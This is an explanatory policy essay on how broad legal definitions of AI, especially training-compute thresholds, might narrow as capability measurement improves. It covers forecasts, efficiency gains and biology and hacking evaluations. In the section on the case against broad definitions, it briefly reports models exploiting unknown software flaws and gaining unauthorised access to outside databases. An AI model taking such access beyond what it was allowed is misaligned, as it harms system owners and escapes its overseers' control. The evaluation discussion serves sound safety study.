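# How broad legal definitions of AI should narrow as measurement improves

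## Why would a lawmaker define AI too broadly on purpose?

A law that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) has to define which systems it covers. This is hard because the term includes spam filters, chess programs, software that reads medical scans and the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, which pose very different risks. Lawmakers worry most about the few models that might, for instance, help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale. No test yet reliably separates the dangerous models from the harmless ones, so legislatures in Europe and the United States have written broad definitions based on something they can measure, and have told officials to revisit them later. Whether the definitions will narrow, and whether that will happen too late or too soon, depends on how measurement improves and on who has the power to change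 them.

### Two ways for a definition to miss

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that the purpose does give reason to regulate.

A speed limit forbids some low-risk driving and allows some dangerous driving. Suppose a town sets a limit of 50 km/h to prevent deaths. A driver doing 60 on an empty, dry road breaks the limit but endangers almost nobody, while someone doing 50 past a school in thick fog is dangerous but within the limit. The town uses speed anyway because a camera can measure speed but not danger. Speed here is a proxy, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what it is meant to control.

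A definition of AI can include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Many definitions describe AI as a system that can achieve goals in the world. As Schuett points out, a program that plays board games fits that description, though nobody needs to regulate it. A self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians fails at its goals, so it falls outside the definition, even though a regulator should want to cover it.

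Schuett lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable (an official can apply it with little effort, using information normally at hand) and flexible enough to survive technical change. These requirements conflict. The more closely a definition tracks real danger, the harder it usually is to apply, so a rule that people can follow often has to be somewhat over-inclusive. Schuett found that no existing definition of AI met the most important requirements, and suggested that lawmakers drop the term and combine narrower elements instead, such as "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes" built with one particular training method.

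Lawmakers can also have sensible reasons, unrelated to danger, for defining AI broadly. The US defence authorisation act of 2018 defined AI in five alternative ways, one of which covers any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, reports that the drafters preferred comprehensiveness to precision. The Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgeting across a vast bureaucracy, and a loose definition does little harm for that purpose. It causes problems when legislators copy it into laws with quite different goals, and the handbook found that they often reuse definitions this way. A later federal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Read literally,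 it includes autocorrect in a twenty-year-old copy of Microsoft Word, as Good Science Project's *Regulating “AI” Is Confusing* (2024) complained.

### From arithmetic to danger

Laws on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, avoid the vagueness of "intelligence" by counting the arithmetic used in training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and each adjustment takes calculations. Engineers count the total, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week, and 10^26 would take ten times as many.

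A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes two that are now law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though its developer may rebut the presumption. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

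The amount of arithmetic used to train a model matters because it tends to track risk. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, both because a stronger model can do more damage if someone misuses it and because people rely on it for more important tasks.

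Heim and Koessler, who lay out this chain, acknowledge that every link is imprecise and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Capabilities can seem to jump while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes with an attack.

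*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions that stack proxies like this are especially likely to drift from their original purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people start aiming at it. Another is that algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, keeps improving, so a fixed number of operations comes to represent a higher level of capability.

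*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler would use them as an "initial filter" that takes little effort to apply and picks out the models worth examining. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, would then determine most of the developer's obligations. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration, and carries out the full assessment only if it does.

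### The case for starting broad

The main argument is that a law that covers a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork for the developer, while a law that misses a dangerous one could allow mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which is roughly what the frontier statutes mean by catastrophic risk. If c is the cost of covering a model, H is the harm, and p is the probability that coverage prevents the harm, then covering the model is worthwhile whenever p × H is greater than c. For illustration, if c is $1 million and H is $1 billion, coverage is worthwhile for any p above one in a thousand.

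Nobody knows p, so a lawmaker cannot rule out that it is high enough. But if the imagined harm is large enough, the same calculation would justify covering almost anything. The argument is strongest when c is small, and Heim and Koessler conclude that duties should be less costly and less final when they depend on a cruder proxy. They also treat the breadth as temporary. If regulators cover models because those models *might* be dangerous, the threshold should rise as people learn which ones are not, although gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it.

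Another reason is that legislatures are slow. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a US agency can generally clarify a definition in a statute but cannot override it. So if a narrow definition misses a new kind of dangerous model, the regulator has to wait for the legislature to change it. Under a broad definition, the regulator can act at once and, where the statute allows, exempt the harmless cases.

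In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court made the wording of statutory definitions more important by ending the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still explicitly give an agency the job of defining a term, but it can no longer count on agencies to fill gaps that nobody foresaw. Adams and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they infer that Congress must now get its definitions right in the text because it can no longer leave them to agencies.

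A lawmaker may also choose a compute threshold because it is simple to apply. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. Companies that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Capability evaluations can't be run until the model exists, and they usually require some access to it. Outside checking is important. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, and in practice many did nothing.

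A broad law can also produce the evidence needed to narrow it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They see California's frontier law as a partial solution because it requires companies to disclose how they assess and manage risk. Support for this approach extends beyond advocates of heavy regulation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with mandatory disclosure, arguing that detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI.

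The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, offered a bolder defence. Its model bill would require independent audits of frontier systems and create a federal office to issue deployment permits. Critics of an earlier proposal objected that its definition would cover thousands of hobbyists' variants of Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta. The group answered that the definition set the limits of the government's authority, and that the government would not restrict everything within them. Clearly safe models would get a fast-track exemption, and the group planned lower tiers that required reporting but no licence. It also dropped a criterion based on the amount of training data.

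Having the authority to regulate something is different from restricting it. Police may stop any car, for example, but they don't stop most of them. This distinction won't reassure everybody, because a hobbyist covered by the definition still has to know that the exemption exists, apply for it, and trust future officials to keep granting it.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is cost. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" because developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk must still produce risk frameworks, audits and reports. The Cato Institute (2025) adds the opportunity cost, or what the same money and effort would otherwise have produced, and urges state and local governments to hold back. If a firm gives up on a useful model because of the rules, it files no paperwork, so the sum above doesn't count its loss in c.

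This is likely to affect newcomers most. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers smaller and smaller organisations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, accept that startups and academics could face duties meant for much larger companies.

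A broad category also divides regulators' attention among more cases. Bommasani and colleagues looked at systems for reporting accidents in other fields and found that overly inclusive criteria risk "drowning signal in noise". They recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, studying the reports, and widening the criteria if needed. Their advice concerns incidents, not models, but a small office that receives hundreds of safety reports would have much the same problem. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* argues that a "punitive dragnet" would make government learn more slowly. If so, the need for evidence justifies a broad definition only as long as officials have time to read the disclosures.

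Broad rules can also last longer than the reason for them. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. The order has since been revoked, but the threshold remains in three state laws, and Maldonado cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed it by 2030.

Good Science Project would abandon compute thresholds altogether. It argues that they are arbitrary, and that regulating AI by counting operations is like regulating wire fraud by the electricity an office building uses. It wants governments to target the harms themselves, such as fraud, bioweapons or faulty medical software, and much of that is already illegal. This is persuasive for fraud, but much less so for harms that no court could remedy afterwards, which a law has to prevent to be of any use. The essay also described many worries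 about AI as mostly hypothetical, which was easier to defend in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents strengthen the case for having a threshold, but they don't show that it should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

Starting with a broad definition seems defensible if the law imposes only light duties and someone has the power and the obligation to remove cases later. Even sceptics of regulation can accept a law on those terms. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the value of the state's law depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

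### Four ways to narrow

Narrowing is any change that takes cases out of a definition. There are four basic ways to do it:

- Raise the number. The Clinton administration repeatedly lifted the processing-speed limit in US export controls on supercomputers as ordinary computers caught up with it.
- Add a condition. The final text of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a newly trained model only if it passed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train.
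- Exempt a class. The US Fair Labor Standards Act frees businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties.
- Replace the proxy with a better measure. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks.

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to narrow the definition, but it exempts models by size without anyone checking whether they are safe. Replacing the proxy is the hardest, because it requires capability evaluations that both regulators and developers trust. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that laws allow both kinds of change, so that officials can replace a metric that is no longer useful instead of only adjusting its threshold.

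A new test can also widen a law. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. The second test brought in capable models that had needed less compute. A capability measure may give regulators equally good grounds to exempt a harmless model trained with 10^27 operations and to cover a dangerous one trained with 10^24.

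## Why does a fixed compute threshold catch too much and too little at once?

A compute threshold written into law stays the same until somebody changes it. As budgets grow and chips get cheaper, the law covers more and more models, while more efficient algorithms let some very capable ones stay below the threshold.

### Growing budgets push more models over the line

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models and their estimated training compute, found that only 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By 2024 it had counted 81. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number at at least 324, although part of that increase may come from a more thorough search. If a legislature had set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to cover a handful of the largest models, its law would have covered hundreds within five years, many of them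 trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for the leading model.

In Epoch AI's central scenario, investment in the largest training run triples each year. Together with cheaper computation and longer runs, this multiplies the compute of the largest run by about 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. President Biden's order introduced the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass it, 16 months later.

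Heim and Koessler describe three places where a regulator can set a threshold. A threshold above every existing model covers only future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, and may miss dangerous models that already exist. A threshold level with the leading models lets the government check what developers say about them. A threshold below the leading models gives a margin of safety but is the most likely to burden harmless models. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed 10^26 above the leading models and 10^25 level with them. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold that starts above the leading models ends up below them, without any decision to change what it covers.

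*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. The forecast starts from the world's total AI computing power. One analysis suggested that this total grows 3.4 times a year, while the historical record for training suggested 6.3 times. The forecast uses a weighted average of about 4.1, with the lower figure given three times the weight of the higher. It assumes that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

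Finally, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, developers used about 90% of it on models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and about 9% on models between ten and a hundred times smaller than the largest. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern back to 2017 and assumed it would continue. Since nobody knows how large the largest model will be, they let its share of the year's total vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, and ran the calculation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the runs.

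| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The yearly additions grow too. On the median forecast, 22 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and 48 will do so in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its ranges, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the evidence. The number of models that a law covers may also differ from the number above its threshold. For example, some models never reach the European market, while a firm that modifies another firm's model may take on legal duties. The medians are more likely to be too low than too high because the underlying database includes only notable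 models.

Epoch AI's own forecast starts from the largest training run instead of the world's total computing power, but reaches a similar result. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, with a central estimate of 235 for 2030. The projection falls to about 10 in 2027 and 61 in 2030 if investment stalls, and rises to about 80 and 528 if it booms. Even in the slowest scenario, the number of models above the threshold grows sixfold in three years.

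Models above a compute threshold are hard to count. A list that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2025 has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI put two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, above 10^26, but labeled the figure for Claude speculative. It thought another 22 models were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it.

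Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's list gives the same figure.

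Many developers publish neither number. In those cases Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

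The method assumes that a good model must have taken a lot of compute to train. That assumption gets weaker every year as training methods improve, though Epoch AI tried to correct for this progress by comparing models only with fairly efficient ones.

### Better methods lower the compute that a capability needs

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. If C0 is the compute that a capability takes today, t is the number of months that pass, and h is the halving time in months, then the compute needed for equal capability is

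C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

If a capability requires 10^26 FLOP today and that requirement halves every eight months (h = 8), it will be 10^26 × 2^(−12/8), or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, after a year. A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings, so the requirement will reach 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months. A developer who has to report a model under a 10^26 threshold today could train an equally capable one two or three years later without having to report it.

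The result depends heavily on the halving time, h. The tenfold fall takes less than 17 months if h is five months, and almost four years if h is fourteen months. A legislature that reviewed its threshold every two years would act much too slowly in the first case and easily often enough in the second.

Heim and Koessler discuss effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to match a given model using the methods of some earlier date. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year and methods become 2.8 times more efficient each year (as an eight-month halving time in required compute implies), the effective compute of the leading model grows about thirteenfold a year. A threshold set in plain FLOP accounts only for the 4.6-fold growth in training runs.

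Heim and Koessler advise against writing effective compute into law for now. In 2024 they found only a few papers on algorithmic efficiency, and no agreement on what kind of performance to hold constant or at what stage of a model's development to measure it. A regulator could hold loss constant, which is easy to measure and changes smoothly but is a poor guide to what a model can do. It could instead use tests of practical skills, which are more closely related to risk but whose scores can jump suddenly.

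OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and the developer's software rewards it for doing well.

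*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149. So anyone who measured efficiency by pretraining loss would miss almost all of the large gain in capability between GPT-4o and o1.

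How a regulator should respond depends on where the gains come from, which is disputed. If they come from better pretraining, the regulator can lower the threshold. If they come from reinforcement learning, it also has to decide whether to count the compute used in that stage. If they come from the model using more compute when it answers, no limit on training compute will fully capture them.

Newer estimates of the pace are mostly informal. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the online forum LessWrong, guessed that new pretraining methods had made training about three times more efficient in 2026. If that took a full year, the halving time would be about seven and a half months, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. One forum user's guess can't establish the current pace, but it doesn't suggest that progress has slowed.

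### Anthropic's models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the clearest evidence that capable models now fall below a threshold in force. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less.

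*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds McCandlish's explanation that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. That would shorten h in the formula.

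According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, so Anthropic did not get a low number by leaving out later stages. But Nesov pointed out that the statement, which is limited by the word "most", leaves room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. A developer's strongest model may therefore cross the threshold while several nearly as strong do not.

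Anthropic has an interest here, since it has been recommending a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June, but there are two reasons to take its disclosure seriously. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. AI companies also usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing them hurt Anthropic competitively.

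McCandlish's statement also suggests that outside estimates should be treated with some care. In 2025 Epoch AI guessed that Claude Opus 4 had taken 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The statement does not cover that model, which came out before 2026, but if later and better Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, the guess may well be too high. Some of the models that forecasters expect to exceed the threshold may never do so.

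Differences between developers can make a threshold too broad and too narrow at the same time. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, well above the threshold in the state laws. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are below it, although they are more capable. If Grok-3 turns out to be harmless and one of those Claude models does not, the threshold wrongly covers the first and misses the second. Neither more frequent reviews nor a better estimate of h would fix this, because any single number applies equally to efficient and wasteful developers.

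### Capability from outside the count

Besides improving algorithms, developers can use distillation to make a model more capable without increasing its training compute. They train a small model on the output of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large model's ability without repeating the computation that produced it.

Distillation can take very little compute. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 could write 10 billion tokens of training examples using about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a four-thousandth of what its own training took. Heim and Koessler quote an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act that says a model's training total should include "synthetic data generation". Read plainly, this covers the compute used to write the examples, but the passage does not mention the much larger amount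 used to train the model that wrote them.

A distilled model is generally weaker than the larger model it learned from, which has to be built first. A compute threshold might therefore still cover the first model with a new dangerous ability but miss the distilled models that follow, because they take less compute to train.

Reinforcement learning adds to training compute, so a law can count it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because work after pretraining usually added about 1% to the total and measuring every modified version of a model would have been very burdensome. They knew that such work could improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but they thought it unlikely to let a model overtake rivals pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute.

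That advice has held up only in part. The scores for o1 and o3 show how much a developer can gain after pretraining, and Anthropic now has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to 凤凰网. A compute count that ignored this stage would miss a growing part of what makes models capable. The scores are still consistent with the prediction about overtaking, however. Epoch AI thinks o3 was probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. It estimates training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, the model that o3 beat. On these figures, o3 overcame a gap of less than a factor of two.

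A legal threshold that counts only pretraining compute would also give companies a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that voluntary limits on pretraining alone would cause the same shift, and thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended.

Developers can also have a model do more computation each time it answers, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying several solutions and comparing them. A training threshold does not count this computation, so the same model can be more or less capable depending on how much compute it uses on each question. This is why Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores.

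A model that benefits from both pretraining and reasoning at the time of answering is harder to classify by its training compute than one that benefits from pretraining alone. Caputo (2025) raised this problem early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Caputo argued that laws on frontier AI largely assume that more pretraining is the route to more advanced capabilities, but that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" and the major companies were turning to reasoning. Pretraining has kept improving, and Kaplan's article shows the pretraining loss of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models falling over time. But the companies did turn to reasoning as well, so lawmakers still face the problem.

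### Absolute danger or distance from the leaders

A threshold can cover more models over time without becoming over-inclusive. A model trained with 10^26 operations today is normally more capable than one trained with the same amount two years ago. If models at that level were dangerous then, today's are at least as dangerous unless society has become better at coping with them, and a law that covers eighty of them is not too broad. The larger number is a problem if the models were never dangerous, or if the law was meant to cover only the few most advanced models of the day.

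Heim and Koessler argue that better algorithms can justify either lowering or raising a compute threshold. Lowering it keeps the same level of capability covered as that capability comes to require less compute. But more startups and academic groups can then reach that capability, and raising the threshold would reduce the burden on them and on the officials who oversee them.

Better algorithms make a capability cheaper, but they do not make 10^26 operations cheaper. Cheaper chips do, and Heim and Koessler point out that they leave the risk from a model above the threshold unchanged. Efficiency burdens small developers mainly when the regulator responds by lowering the threshold. A regulator that lowers it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations to keep covering a dangerous capability has to start supervising organisations with a tenth of the budget.

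They add that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall. It could fall more slowly, stay where it is, or even rise if defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, or if institutions learn to handle a capability that once seemed alarming.

Which way the threshold should move therefore depends on whether the law has an absolute target, a level of danger that stays the same however far the leading developers advance, or a relative one, set by distance from the leaders. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as targeting a moving group of models, because it refers to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced ones. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also used a relative standard when he complained that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 100 times below the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks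 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported.

Suppose the 10^26 threshold was right when it was set in October 2023, and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations about 38 months later, in December 2026. With an absolute target and a halving time of eight months, the threshold should by then have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^24, so the law should cover the model. With a halving time of fourteen months, the threshold should have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^25, which would still narrowly cover it.

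Now suppose the law is meant to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold would be 10^26 and the law would not cover the imaginary model. The model and its dangers are the same in both cases. A lawmaker who looked only at its training compute could not tell whether the law should cover it.

A relative target keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A relative target also directs the regulator's attention to the models most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

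A threshold set relative to the largest existing model ties each developer's duties to what its competitors do. Before Grok-3 came out, the largest model in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would have applied at or above 5 × 10^24. After Grok-3, it would have applied only at or above 4.6 × 10^25. A company planning a new model the size of Llama 3.1 would have been covered in January 2025 and exempt in March because a rival had trained a larger model.

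Training compute is also a poor measure of who leads. With the largest models at 10^27 FLOP, a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of that would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The American state laws mix the two targets. They justify their duties by the risk of catastrophic harm, which is an absolute standard, but apply them to "frontier" models, which implies a comparison with the leading models. This made little difference while the most capable models were also the only ones anybody suspected were dangerous. It matters more once many developers can match the capabilities of earlier frontier models. A legislature worried about biological weapons still has reason to care about a model that can help make one, even if a hundred others can too.

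## Can dangerous capabilities be measured well enough to narrow a law?

A legislature that cares about what models can do, and not how much arithmetic went into them, needs a way to measure ability. If a test is to decide who must obey a law, it has to be valid, meaning that its score tracks the danger the law is about. It has to be reliable, so that two competent testers who examine the same model reach the same answer. The result has to arrive early enough for somebody to act on it. Outsiders also have to be able to check it, because the developer gains from a low score. (California's frontier law asks officials to weigh similar points when they propose a new definition.)

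Training compute is easy to count, known early and fairly easy to check, but it is a poor guide to danger. Capability tests ought to be better guides, but so far they are noisier, slower and harder for outsiders to verify.

### Biology on paper and at the bench

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous biological ability is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about problems that come up in virus experiments, and the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports scores of about 52% for the best models, 30% for a model from 2024, and 22% for human experts. A law covering every model that beat the experts would therefore have covered the 2024 model.

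Researchers run uplift studies to learn whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the work, which an exam can't show. They give one group a model and another only the internet, set both the same tasks and compare the results. Two uplift studies published in February 2026 used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. But the groups were small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific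 backgrounds did the coding tasks.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without instruction. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 finished this core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

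The laboratory trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

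The trial would also have been too slow for a regulator deciding whether to exempt those models. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper came out six months later, after the developers had released newer models.

Uplift studies are hard to compare because each team decides for itself who counts as a novice and how much improvement matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by setting the criteria in advance. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which develops its own models. Some participants planned an attack using only public tools, some used the model from the start, and some made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

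Some of the model-assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions. But Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material improvement over public tools for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. So a law based on the quality of a model's instructions might cover the model in more fields than a law based on how much the model adds to an internet search.

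The choice of baseline matters too. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection compared its new Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The trial was small and had no laboratory check, and its result was not statistically significant.

Comparing a new model with an existing one would be a bad way to decide what a law covers, because a model could escape the law by being no more dangerous than the last one that escaped it. The comparison is still a sensible way to judge whether releasing the new model would make things worse. The internet is also becoming a less stable baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so people in a control group may get its help unintentionally.

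*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing a formal hypothesis, partly because regulators did not yet need a "go/no-go" result. A law that exempted models based on uplift studies would need that kind of result.

### Hacking tests and the length of tasks

Tests of hacking ability come closer to real conditions, because real attacks also take place on computers. A tester can put a model in a sealed network with a flawed program and have software check whether the model broke in. The real intrusions that Singer and colleagues mention in *Trust but Verify* show that some models can also do this outside a test. The score is still an imperfect measure of danger, because defenders use the same skill to find and fix flaws, and a practice network usually has no security staff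 who might notice the attack.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, includes cybersecurity tasks in a broader measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has a model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

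p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

A law would have to say how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Let h be the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and let β set how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With illustrative values of 12 hours for h and 0.6 for β, that is about 70 minutes. The same model could therefore be rated at 12 hours under a 50% threshold or 70 minutes under an 80% threshold.

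Time horizons have grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The trend seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An individual model's horizon was much less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a serious problem for a law, which has to classify each model as above or below a threshold.

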